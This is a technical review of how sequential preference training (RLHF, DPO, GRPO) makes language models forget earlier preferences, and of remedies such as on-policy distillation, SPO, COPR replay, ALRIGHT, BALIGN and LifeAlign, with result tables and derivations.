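The chat score in the next table is the average of WildBench, AlpacaEval and a creative writing test. WildBench and AlpacaEval compare a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The average can be negative because WildBench scores range from −100 to 100. The chat-only figures for Llama come from an earlier method that the researchers treat as equivalent to their own chat stage.

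| Training | Qwen: chat | Qwen: mathematics | Llama: chat | Llama: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 47.9 | 54.8 | 29.2 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics only | 3.3 | 61.3 | – | – |
| Chat, then mathematics | 41.0 | 60.4 | −0.1 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 38.3 | 60.0 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| Both at once | 38.0 | 58.9 | 23.4 | 34.1 |

Mathematics training lowered Qwen's chat score by 6.9 points and Llama's by 29.3. About 80% of Llama's drop came from WildBench, where its score fell from 35.6 to −35.0, but it also fell by 9.1 points on AlpacaEval and 8.0 on creative writing.

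Qwen's results don't clearly show the asymmetric forgetting that Cai and colleagues describe. They call it asymmetric because Qwen's mathematics score fell by only 1.3 points when chat training came second. But the chat-only and mathematics-only models differ by only 6.5 points on the mathematics score, compared with 44.6 points on the chat score. Relative to these gaps, Qwen lost 20% on mathematics and 15% on chat. Llama's loss of chat ability is stronger evidence that preferences are at risk.

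Qwen did no better when it learned chat and mathematics together, so training in sequence isn't the only cause of its shortfall. Llama did far better on chat with joint training than when it learned mathematics last, with almost the same mathematics score, so most of its loss looks like forgetting that a better procedure could have avoided. The two objectives are also more compatible for Qwen than these results suggest, because joint training with an adjustment for conflicting gradients reached 50.6 on chat and 60.0 on mathematics.

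Longer training in the second stage increased forgetting. After four epochs of chat training, Qwen scored 50.7 on chat. Two epochs of mathematics training then lowered this score to 47.2, and four epochs lowered it to 40.3.

### Rigidity: when an earlier stage limits a later one

Cai and colleagues also found that an earlier stage can make it harder to learn the next one, which they call rigidity. Qwen reached 47.9 on chat when it trained on chat alone, but only 38.3 when it had trained on mathematics first. The reverse effect was small: mathematics training after chat ended 0.9 points below mathematics training alone. (The paper's text gives this gap as 1.3, but its table gives 0.9.)

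Their explanation involves entropy, which measures how varied a model's responses are. Mathematics training usually lowered it, while chat training usually raised it. If a model writes eight similar answers to a request for advice, GRPO has little difference between them to learn from, and a better style of answer may never appear. So training on the model's own responses, which keeps it close to its earlier behaviour, can also prevent it from learning something new.

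The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Entropy on chat prompts was lower when Qwen had trained on mathematics first. But doubling the length of the mathematics stage didn't make the problem worse, and the later chat score rose from 38.3 to 39.3. Llama showed no rigidity in chat, scoring 31.0 after mathematics and chat, compared with 29.2 after chat alone.

Rigidity can make it better to train preferences first, even though training them last would avoid forgetting them. Qwen ended with a higher chat score when chat came first, because it forgot 6.9 points in that order but failed to learn 9.6 points in the other. Llama's chat score was higher when chat came last.

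The researchers also added instruction following as a third stage for Qwen. This lowered the chat score from 41.0 to 31.5 in one order and from 38.3 to 20.3 in the other. The reward in this stage was the share of constraints that the answer satisfied, regardless of the answer's quality. Wang and colleagues had found that this kind of reward damages what RLHF teaches.

When the order was mathematics, chat and then instruction following, the mathematics score dropped from 60.0 to 0.9. A breakdown in the format of the model's answers seems much more likely than a loss of all its mathematical knowledge, since Qwen scored 54.8 with no mathematics stage. In preliminary tests, mathematics scores also fell sharply during chat training, unless the mathematics stage rewarded a strict answer format.

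### What may reconcile the results

The results probably differ in large part because the starting models did. Nvidia's models had already learned conversation, mathematics and programming from millions of supervised examples, so reinforcement learning refined existing abilities. Cai and colleagues started from pretrained models, which had to learn much more from reinforcement learning.

The results from their two models are consistent with the idea that forgetting depends on how far the later stage moves the model. After chat training, the mathematics stage raised Qwen's mathematics score by 5.6 points and Llama's by 31.0 points, and Llama lost far more of its chat ability. But two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and neither study reports the KL divergences needed for a direct test.

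The developers' choices probably matter too. For Nvidia's pipeline, Wang and colleagues removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts, adjusted the instruction-following stage to protect the gains from RLHF, and chose the order of the stages after trying others. Cai and colleagues studied a simple sequence. Together, the two studies show that a carefully designed sequence can work, but that on-policy training alone doesn't guarantee success.

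Some of the difference may come from the tests. Nvidia's team describes a later version of ArenaHard as measuring creative writing and open-ended problems in programming and mathematics. If the original version also contains many technical requests, a model that gets better at mathematics and programming could score higher even if it gets worse at ordinary conversation.

### How the order changed in Nvidia's next model

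Nvidia's next model put the stages in a different order. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, describe a model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. After supervised fine-tuning, it went through these stages:

1. Instruction following
2. Several domains together: science questions, tool use and structured output
3. On-policy distillation, which recovers lost abilities
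4. RLHF
5. Long documents
6. Competitive programming
7. Software engineering

Yang and colleagues argue that no order of stages is best for every model. Their rule is to minimise harmful interference between stages while giving priority to the most important abilities. They train different kinds of tasks together when the tasks don't interfere. They kept the long-document stage separate because mixing in other tasks harmed unrelated abilities.

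The biggest change was to put instruction following before RLHF. The team had found that instruction-following training could harm the model's alignment with human preferences, while the new RLHF stage had a negligible effect on instruction following, so it made sense to run RLHF second and use it to repair the harm. The new order also removed the need for a reward model in the instruction-following stage. On IFBench, a test of unfamiliar constraints, the model scored 83.1% after instruction-following training, and the finished model scored 82.9%.

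This seems to contradict the earlier pipeline's results, which were much worse when the two stages were reversed. But the RLHF stage had also changed. It lasted about 30 steps instead of 800, and the team added a KL penalty to preserve other abilities. The new reward model was larger and reasoned about pairs of answers before scoring them, while the earlier one gave each answer a single score. The team also stopped training on answers without reasoning, because that training had caused a loss in instruction following that they couldn't fully repair. Any of these changes could explain why RLHF did less damage, and the report doesn't separate their effects.

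Yang and colleagues also make more cautious claims about forgetting than the first Nvidia report does. They say that a good order of stages greatly reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it, and that scores still fluctuated as the number of training environments grew.

### Recovering a preference by on-policy distillation

The proposed remedy is on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, a student model is trained to imitate answers that a teacher model generates. In the on-policy version, the student generates the answers and the teacher scores every token.

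The teachers are earlier copies of the same model, each chosen for something it does well. The supervised model served as the mathematics teacher. For human preferences, the team applied RLHF directly to the supervised model and used the result as a teacher. The third teacher came from the instruction-following and mixed-domain stages, which had just finished.

Training then repeats the following steps:

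1. Pick a prompt from one of these areas, along with the teacher for that area.
2. Let the student write a response.
3. For every token in the response, compare the probability that the teacher gives it with the probability that the student gives it.
4. Make the token more likely if the teacher's probability is higher, and less likely if it is lower.

The comparison in step 3 gives each token *y*<sub>t</sub> an advantage:

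$$a_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.39. If the teacher gives it only 1%, the advantage is about −2.30. Adding up the advantages in a response gives the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the whole response. Averaged over the student's responses, this is

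$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{student}}}\Big[\sum_t a_t\Big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{student}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}})$$

Training therefore reduces the KL divergence between the student and the teacher for each kind of prompt, so the student can move towards the RLHF teacher on ordinary requests and towards the mathematics teacher on mathematics problems. An ordinary KL penalty instead pulls the model towards a single reference on the current stage's prompts.

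The feedback is also much more detailed than in GRPO, where every token in a response shares one advantage. The next table compares distillation with RLHF from the same starting point on the two parts of ArenaHard v2.

| Training | Steps | Hard requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

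Distillation matched RLHF on creative writing and beat it on hard requests in about a third of the steps, which shows that a model can quickly pick up a preference from a copy that already has it. But the comparison leaves out the training of the RLHF teacher, so it doesn't show that distillation takes less training to teach a preference for the first time. Yang and colleagues don't say how the supervised model scored before the earlier stages, so it is unclear how much of the gain was recovery and how much was new.

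After RLHF, the model went through three more stages without a human-preference reward. The finished model scored 88.2 on hard requests and 78.7 on creative writing, so any loss after RLHF can't have been severe. Without scores from just after RLHF, smaller losses could have gone unnoticed.

Wang and colleagues contrast their approach of training on one domain at a time with that used for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose developers mixed prompts from different reasoning domains in joint reinforcement learning. Combining everything in one model also has drawbacks. The Qwen team first released Qwen3 models that could answer with or without reasoning, but later returned to separate models for the two modes.

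On-policy distillation could also help people who adapt a released model without access to its preference data. The released model could serve as the teacher, so they would need prompts but not the original preference pairs or reward model. The student could recover whatever preferences the released model still had, but only if the prompts covered the situations where those preferences matter.

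## Which changes to the loss or the data keep earlier preferences?

The most dependable way to keep earlier preferences is to include some of the old data in later training. In one test, including 1% of it prevented much of the forgetting. A developer who still has the earlier models but not their data can instead add a term for the earlier preference to the later stage's loss. This worked well in experiments where both objectives applied to the same responses, but it may do little where they don't. When the objectives conflict, preserving the old one with either method means meeting the new one less fully.

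### Adding the earlier reward to the later loss

In sequential DPO, nothing in the second stage's loss refers to the first objective. Lou and colleagues change this with Sequential Preference Optimization (SPO). Its first stage is ordinary DPO, which turns the base model π<sub>0</sub> into π<sub>1</sub> and implicitly learns a reward *r*<sub>1</sub>. The second stage then solves a constrained problem:

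$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r_2(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1) \le H_0, \quad \mathbb{E}[r_1(x,y)] \ge H_1$$

The model should earn as much of the second reward as it can without moving too far from π<sub>1</sub> or letting the average first reward drop below *H*<sub>1</sub>. The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price on each constraint. With β as the price of moving away and α as the value of the first reward relative to the second, the problem becomes ordinary RLHF with *r*<sub>2</sub> + α*r*<sub>1</sub> as the reward. Its optimum has the familiar form:

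$$\pi_2^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_2(x)}\,\pi_1(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The next steps follow the derivation of DPO. Solving for the second reward gives *r*<sub>2</sub> = β log(π<sub>2</sub>/π<sub>1</sub>) − α*r*<sub>1</sub> + β log *Z*<sub>2</sub>. The first stage gives *r*<sub>1</sub> = β log(π<sub>1</sub>/π<sub>0</sub>), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For each pair in the second stage, let

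$$\varphi_i = \log\frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Then βφ<sub>1</sub> is the reward margin that the first stage gave the pair. It is positive if the first stage favoured the response that the second stage's raters chose. The terms that depend only on the prompt cancel, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\varphi_2 - \alpha\beta\varphi_1)\big]$$

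Setting α to zero gives sequential DPO. The loss uses the log-probabilities that the two earlier models assign to the new pairs, but no labels from the first stage.

Substituting π<sub>1</sub> ∝ π<sub>0</sub> exp(*r*<sub>1</sub>/β) into the optimum shows what α does under perfect training:

$$\pi_2^* \propto \pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\,r_1 + r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

Sequential DPO gives each reward a weight of 1, while SPO gives the first reward a weight of 1 + α. Joint training with the same reward weights would produce the same model. In the ideal case, SPO is therefore a way to favour the earlier objective after the model has already been trained on it.

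### How the loss treats agreement and disagreement

Suppose a model is trained for harmlessness and then for helpfulness, and the helpfulness data includes two pairs of responses. The first pair answers a question about a tax form, and the accurate answer is better under both objectives than the one that recommends hiding income. The second pair responds to a request for a robbery plan. The helpfulness raters chose the plan, but the refusal is better under the harmlessness objective.

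The size of the update from each pair is proportional to

$$\sigma(-\beta\varphi_2 + \alpha\beta\varphi_1)$$

At the start of the second stage, φ<sub>2</sub> is zero. If the first stage gave each pair a margin of +2 or −2, the weights are as follows.

| | Tax form (objectives agree) | Robbery (objectives disagree) |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage margin, βφ<sub>1</sub> | +2 | −2 |
| Weight with α = 0 (sequential DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
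| Weight with α = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Weight with α = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The weight is never negative, so an update on the robbery pair still pushes the model towards the plan, but less strongly. SPO can reverse the push only if some raters chose the refusal. If 70% of raters preferred the plan, sequential DPO would settle at a second-stage margin of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in the plan's favour. SPO would settle at 0.65 with α = 0.1, and at −0.15 with α = 0.5, which strengthens the refusal. Most preference data has one label per pair, so raising α would mainly slow the loss of the earlier preference on any single pair.

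Even a small α, such as the 0.1 that Lou and colleagues used, can change the weights enough to nearly cancel the overall push against the first objective. Suppose 63% of the second-stage pairs contradict the first stage, roughly as in their altered safety data, and every pair has a first-stage margin of 5. Under sequential DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the initial push against the first objective is 0.63 × 0.5 − 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.13. With α = 0.1, the weight is 0.378 for pairs that contradict the first stage and 0.622 for the rest, which reduces the push to 0.63 × 0.378 − 0.37 × 0.622 ≈ 0.008.

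### What SPO protected and what it cost

SPO, the protected method in the experiment with altered safety data, kept a 7B model from refusing safe questions through all five epochs and preserved almost all of its earlier helpfulness. The next table gives SPO's win rate against other 7B models, as judged by GPT-4, on prompts from the two halves of the Anthropic data.

| SPO compared with | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
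|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | 81.5% | 41.9% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 47.9% | 63.3% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 64.6% | 48.1% |
| DPO on one set of mixed labels | 87.3% | 57.7% |

The SPO model came close to each specialist on that specialist's own objective. However, the sequential model gave a better answer than SPO to most harmlessness prompts (first row). This disadvantage disappeared at 13B, where the sequential model had collapsed into very simple replies.

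When Lou and colleagues raised α, the helpfulness reward went up and the harmlessness reward went down. They also suggest adjusting α automatically during training to hold the earlier reward near a chosen level, which may be easier than guessing a weight in advance.

The mixed-label model is a poor test of joint training. The researchers labelled its data by harmlessness first, and when both responses in a pair were harmless, they ranked them at random. This discarded the helpfulness labels for those pairs, so the model's weak helpfulness is to be expected.

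Merging separately trained models also fell short, mainly in helpfulness. Lou and colleagues merged a helpful model with a harmless one, and SPO beat the merged model in 79.0% of helpfulness comparisons but only 41.2% of harmlessness comparisons. They suspect that the harmless model had more influence on the merged model because refusals follow a simpler pattern than helpful answers.

### When the later data says something about the earlier objective

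The experiment with four made-up tokens shows more clearly how SPO prevents forgetting, because the objectives in that experiment don't conflict. SPO kept all four tokens in half of its responses.

In the second stage, each response had a 10% chance of containing the first token, so about 9% of pairs had it only in the chosen response and another 9% only in the rejected one. Under sequential DPO, these two groups have opposite effects, which cancel out. SPO gives more weight to the first group because the first-stage model already favours those chosen responses. As a result, random variation in the later data consistently trains the model to keep the token.

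SPO also protects the oldest objective most. If every stage uses the same α and reaches its optimum, the reward from the first of four stages gets a final weight of 1 + 3α, the second 1 + 2α, and the third 1 + α. The survival rates of the first three tokens followed the same order, from highest to lowest.

This mechanism works only if the two responses in later pairs differ on the earlier objective. If a helpfulness stage contains only requests about letters and tax forms, and the responses in each pair are equally harmless, φ<sub>1</sub> should be close to zero and SPO reduces to sequential DPO. SPO would then do little to preserve a learned refusal to help with a robbery. In all of Lou and colleagues' experiments, the same responses could be judged on every objective, so the experiments don't test this harder case.

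SPO also requires both π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>0</sub>, and a developer who adapts a released chat model may not have the version from before its safety training. Lou and colleagues say SPO takes little compute because it can reuse log-probabilities from earlier rounds. This is true when every stage uses the same responses, but the developer must first run the earlier models on any new ones.

### Replaying old data towards a fixed target

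Replay supplies the missing prompts directly, and its simplest form reuses the old preference pairs with the DPO loss. This loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a model trained repeatedly on the same few pairs may overfit them.

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, propose replaying old examples towards a fixed target instead. Their method, Continual Optimal Policy Regularization, works as follows:

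1. Take a prompt with *J* responses ranked by people, and give the responses evenly spaced scores. The response in position *j*, counting from the worst, gets *A*<sub>j</sub> = (2*j* − *J* − 1)/*J*. For two responses, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5.
2. Use the model from the previous stage to compute a target probability for each response relative to the others on the list.
3. Train the model to match these targets.
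4. Store a small share of the prompts, together with their responses and targets.
5. In later stages, penalise the model for moving away from the stored targets.

The target in step 2 is

$$P_t^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\,e^{A(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{t-1}(y' \mid x)\,e^{A(y')/\beta}}$$

where the sum covers only the listed responses. This is the optimum behind DPO, restricted to a short list so that *Z*(*x*) cancels. If the previous model finds two responses equally likely and β is 1, the target is 73% for the better response and 27% for the worse one. Replay pulls the model back to 73% whether it has drifted below or above that figure. DPO would keep pushing the percentage up.

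Matching relative probabilities doesn't stop all the listed responses from becoming less likely, so COPR adds a supervised loss on the best one.

Another version of the method, *COPR* (2024), also adjusts the strength of the penalty. For each earlier stage *i*, it measures

$$J_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{R}_i}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_i^*)\big] - d_i$$

Here *R*<sub>i</sub> is the stored data and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the divergence at the start of the new stage. If the model drifts further from the old targets than it was then, *J*<sub>i</sub> becomes positive and the weight on the penalty grows. If the model moves closer, the weight shrinks. Because the weight adjusts in this way, the developer doesn't have to choose a fixed balance between old and new preferences.

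### How well COPR worked

In the main test, Llama 7B trained on three tasks in a row: answering questions from the Anthropic data, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. COPR replayed 5% of the old data by default. A separate automatic judge scored the model's output on each task from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions | Summaries | Film reviews | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
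| Supervised training in sequence | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.580 | −0.043 |
| Supervised training on all tasks together | 0.825 | 0.781 | 0.641 | – |
| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.860 | 0.783 | 0.679 | −0.029 |
| RLHF retrained on old and new data | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | – |

COPR finished ahead of DPO with replay on every task and came close to full retraining. Its advantage on the first two tasks came from learning them better, since it forgot slightly more of them. Its average on those tasks fell from about 0.851 just after training on each one to 0.822 at the end, while the average for DPO with replay fell from about 0.826 to 0.802. The earlier averages add the drop measured by backward transfer (BWT) to the final averages.

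The supervised rows show a similar result. Sequential training hurt performance on film reviews more than on either of the other tasks, even though film reviews came last and the model had no chance to forget them. Part of the harm therefore came from failing to learn the new task.

*COPR* also reports results for different amounts of replay. The first row of the next table comes from a run without the penalty on old data.

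| Old data replayed | Average final score | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | −0.054 |
| 1% | 0.764 | −0.041 |
| 2% | 0.778 | −0.022 |
| 5% | 0.774 | −0.029 |
| 10% | 0.784 | −0.019 |

Replaying 1% of the data, about 350 question-answering prompts and 150 Reddit posts, produced three quarters of the improvement from replaying 10%. The 2% run slightly outperformed the 5% run, so small differences between rows probably mean little.

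The adjustable weight adds less than the old data does. The full method reached an average final score of 0.774, compared with 0.761 when the weight was fixed at 1. With the weight fixed, the threshold *d*<sub>i</sub> is a constant that has no effect on the gradient, so the method amounts to ordinary replay towards the stored targets. A separate run with ordinary replay scored 0.755.

The order of the tasks affected forgetting more than it affected average final scores. Backward transfer (BWT), which is negative when performance on earlier tasks falls, ranged from −0.049 when summaries came first and film reviews last to −0.006 when film reviews came first and questions last. Average final scores ranged only from 0.762 to 0.784. In the default order, performance on the previous task dropped sharply when a new one began, and COPR reduced this drop but did not eliminate it.

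These results provide little evidence about objectives that conflict on the same request. Reddit posts are easy to distinguish from film reviews, and learning to write positive reviews doesn't conflict with writing good summaries. The question-answering stage also combined helpfulness with harmlessness, so its score can't be used to determine whether the model kept refusing harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues built a second test from Reddit questions in 18 subject areas, such as baking and physics, split into three stages. This is closer to a gradual change in what people want, but the stages still differ more in subject than in objective.

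GPT-4 and human judges also preferred COPR's answers to those from DPO with replay. The two results aren't independent, because the human evaluation started from GPT-4's assessment.

Replay was less effective in the six-task sequence that Li and colleagues tested. It prevented only about a quarter of the forgetting that the model judge measured, perhaps because the heavy supervised training at each stage outweighed the replayed examples.

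### Training on everything at once

A developer who has all the old data can train on it together with the new data. This retraining gave the best score on all three tasks in the COPR results (last row). But each update repeats all the earlier training, so the compute required grows with every stage.

Joint training prevents the order of the stages from determining the outcome, but the objectives can still conflict, so the developer has to choose how much weight to give each one.

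Two preference datasets have the same format and can share the DPO loss, so a developer can shuffle their pairs together. Supervised answers need a different loss, and computing both losses at every step takes more memory and time. Fernando and colleagues designed two algorithms to avoid most of this overhead.

### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

ALRIGHT computes only one of the losses at each step:

1. Toss a biased coin that lands heads with probability λ.
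2. On heads, take a DPO step on a batch of preference pairs.
3. On tails, take a supervised step on a batch of target answers.

The average update over the coin tosses equals the gradient of the mixed loss λ*f*<sub>DPO</sub> + (1 − λ)*f*<sub>SFT</sub>. Fernando and colleagues use the same simplified model as in their theorem on sequential training to prove that the expected gap to the best compromise shrinks at least as fast as log *T*/√*T*, where *T* is the number of steps. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 steps reduces that bound about sixfold.

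MAXRIGHT replaces the coin with a comparison. It measures how far each loss is above the best value that training on that objective alone can reach, then works on the one with the larger weighted gap:

$$\lambda\,(f_{\mathrm{DPO}} - f_{\mathrm{DPO}}^*) \quad \text{or} \quad (1-\lambda)\,(f_{\mathrm{SFT}} - f_{\mathrm{SFT}}^*)$$

Suppose λ is 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.60 with a best value of 0.40, and the supervised loss is 1.30 with a best value of 1.20. The weighted gaps are 0.10 for DPO and 0.05 for the supervised loss, so the next step uses DPO because its gap is larger. The developer must first train on each objective separately to estimate the two best values, but can reuse those values for any λ.

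Checking both losses at every step would bring back much of the extra computation, so MAXRIGHT checks both every ten steps. In between, it updates only the gap for the current objective. When it checked only every 1,000 steps, the model swung back and forth between the objectives.

The comparison used Llama-3-8B, with Anthropic preference pairs for DPO and answers written by GPT-4 for supervised training. MMLU measures general knowledge. The win rate is the share of Anthropic prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen response.

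| Method | MMLU, λ = 0.25 | MMLU, λ = 0.5 | MMLU, λ = 0.75 | Win rate, λ = 0.25 | Win rate, λ = 0.5 | Win rate, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Both losses at every step | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

(The sequential runs have no λ. They divided four epochs between supervised training and DPO in the matching proportions.)

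The largest gains over sequential training were 2.8 points on MMLU and 31.1 points in win rate. The MMLU gains are unreliable, because ALRIGHT fell just below the sequential model at λ = 0.5 and MAXRIGHT fell below it at λ = 0.25. The win-rate gains are large in every column. Computing both losses at every step gave similar win rates but took up to 58% more time than sequential training.

In these runs, the sequential model did its supervised training first and DPO last, so its low win rate can't come from forgetting the preference data. The win rates therefore don't prove that alternating protects an earlier preference. The sequential model may have lost the detailed style of GPT-4's answers. When asked what goes in a tackle box, one sequentially trained model began its answer with "Lures for fish. And stuff." The joint methods also had one advantage in the comparison, because their runs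 stopped once they reached a target level of performance, while the sequential runs had no such rule.

Experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model included the more relevant order, DPO followed by supervised training. The models trained in sequence were biased towards the supervised objective, even after five epochs of DPO and only one of supervised training. Changing λ in ALRIGHT produced a range of compromises between the two losses, and MAXRIGHT came closest to the best value of both at once. These results are losses, so they don't show how the models' answers would have differed.

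Both algorithms need the two datasets at the same time, and neither can restore a preference whose data is gone. Neither requires a supervised loss, so they could also alternate between two preference objectives, but Fernando and colleagues didn't test this.

### When the old data is no longer available

A developer who has lost the data but kept the earlier models can use SPO or on-policy distillation. A third option is the method of Zhang and colleagues, which can train a small scoring component along with the language model and later use it to rank new, unlabelled responses. A developer who kept this component could generate new responses to safety prompts and rank them by the earlier preferences, though mistakes in the scores would carry over into the new training.

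A model can also write its own practice examples before the next stage begins, an approach called self-synthesised rehearsal. These examples can preserve only what the model still does, and only for the kinds of prompts the developer includes. For example, a developer adapting a released model for tax advice may not think to include prompts about robberies.

The organisation that ran the first stage could make replay easier for later developers by publishing some of its preference data. A few hundred stored examples were useful in the COPR experiments, so a company that can't release its full dataset might still be able to share a small set.

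### Choosing new data that does less damage

A developer can also try to limit the damage by choosing the new data carefully. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, propose a method called BALIGN, which gives each new preference pair a risk score based on three things:

- how strongly the starting model already favours one of the two responses, per token;
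- how much the responses differ in length;
- how closely the wording resembles general benchmark data.

The model learns little from pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin, and pairs it orders wrongly by a wide margin require large changes to the model. A big difference in length can inflate the update even though it indicates little about quality. The third measure, similarity to the benchmarks, mostly predicts how well the model learns the preference. The model learned less from pairs that resembled the benchmarks.

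BALIGN keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO on each half of the Anthropic data separately. Capability loss is the average drop in score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following. Preference gain is the increase in ranking accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Training data | Helpfulness: capability loss | Helpfulness: preference gain | Harmlessness: capability loss | Harmlessness: preference gain |
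|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.35 | 3.76 | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 | 3.16 | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.86 | 4.61 | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Much of BALIGN's protection against capability loss comes from using less data. Training on a random 5% of the data achieved 73% of BALIGN's reduction in capability loss for helpfulness and 97% for harmlessness. BALIGN has a clearer advantage over random selection in how much of the new preference the model learned.

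Kim and colleagues trained helpfulness and harmlessness in separate runs from the same starting model, so they didn't test whether selection protects a preference learned in an earlier stage. The closest evidence is the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, which the starting model had already learned. The score fell from 80.6 to 70.7 after training on all the helpfulness pairs, but only to 78.5 when BALIGN selected the pairs. With randomly selected pairs it was 80.2, which suggests that using a smaller dataset mattered more here than which pairs were chosen.

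## Can weight constraints or a more robust first stage protect earlier preferences?

Weight constraints and a more robust first stage can both reduce forgetting, but few studies have tested whether they protect an earlier preference from later preference training. Constraining the weights, combined with replay, worked well in one sequence of six tasks. Training the first stage to withstand later changes kept models safer after ordinary fine-tuning, with little loss of other abilities. When the later stage rewarded helpfulness, however, the models that stayed safer were also slightly less helpful. Averaging the weights of two models takes the least compute, but one of the two often dominates the result.

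### A loss that leaves well-learned pairs alone

LifeAlign, the method that Li and colleagues propose, changes the DPO loss, replays old data, trims each stage's weight update, and shrinks the part of the update that overlaps with earlier ones. The changed loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(1 - \sigma(r)\big)^2 \log \sigma(r)$$

where *r* is the reward margin of a pair. Without the squared factor, this is the DPO loss. The factor acts as a gate that shrinks the loss on pairs the model already orders correctly, so that training concentrates on new pairs and on old ones that the model has forgotten. This is a form of focal loss.

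The gate is only 0.25 at a margin of zero, although Li and colleagues state that it stays close to 1 when the margin is zero or negative, which would make the loss nearly identical to DPO's. The size of the update also depends on how the gate changes with *r*, so the last column gives the slope of the full loss relative to DPO's.

| Reward margin *r* | Gate | Size of update relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|
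| −2 | 0.776 | 122% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.014 | 4% |

A pair that the model gets badly wrong receives a slightly larger update than under DPO, and a well-learned pair receives almost none. The loss therefore works roughly as its designers intended, but a pair with a margin of zero receives a smaller update than they suggest.

If training reset the reference model at every stage, as is common in sequential DPO, a well-learned old pair would start each stage with a margin of zero, just like a new pair, and the gate would treat them alike. Li and colleagues call their reference model "unadapted", which suggests that they kept the original one throughout.

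### Trimming each update and shrinking its overlap

For each new task, LifeAlign works as follows:

1. Mix the new data with a buffer of old examples, and train a LoRA adapter on the mixture with the focal loss.
2. Add a random 20% of the new task's data to the buffer, and drop the oldest examples if it is full.
3. Trim the small components from the change in the adapter's weights.
4. Halve the part of the change that overlaps with changes from earlier tasks.
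5. Add the result to the model, and keep a copy for comparison with later tasks.

The trimming in step 3 uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple patterns and gives each one a singular value that measures its size. LifeAlign keeps patterns from largest to smallest until their squared singular values add up to at least 90% of the total. For example, singular values of 4, 2 and 1 have squares of 16, 4 and 1. The largest pattern covers 76% of the total and the largest two cover 95%, so LifeAlign drops the smallest. This assumes that small patterns are mostly noise, though a small pattern could also encode a rare but important behaviour.

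For step 4, LifeAlign writes each trimmed change as one long vector *u* and finds the space that the vectors from earlier tasks span. It then splits *u* into a part inside that space and a part perpendicular to it:

$$u_{\mathrm{refined}} = u_{\perp} + \lambda\,u_{\parallel}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

Suppose there has been one earlier task, whose change pointed along the first axis. A new change of (2, 1) then becomes (1, 1).

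### How LifeAlign compares with other methods

Li and colleagues tested LifeAlign on their six-task sequence, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The scores in the next table come from the model judge. The last column shows the average score just after each task's own stage, calculated by subtracting the effect of later training (BWT × 5/6) from the final score.

| Method | How it limits forgetting | BWT | Final score | Score just after own stage |
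|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | No protection | −9.2 | 39.7 | 47.4 |
| Replay | Mixes in old examples | −6.7 | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks | −11.8 | 46.2 | 56.0 |
| GEM | Uses stored examples to remove conflicting parts of the gradient | −10.5 | 45.2 | 53.9 |
| O-LoRA | Keeps each task's adapter perpendicular to earlier ones | −18.3 | 48.7 | 63.9 |
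| L2P | Freezes the model and learns short prompt vectors | +3.3 | 34.0 | 31.3 |
| CPPO | Weights examples to balance learning and retention | −10.2 | 46.1 | 54.6 |
| LifeAlign | Combines the steps above | +1.3 | 57.4 | 56.3 |
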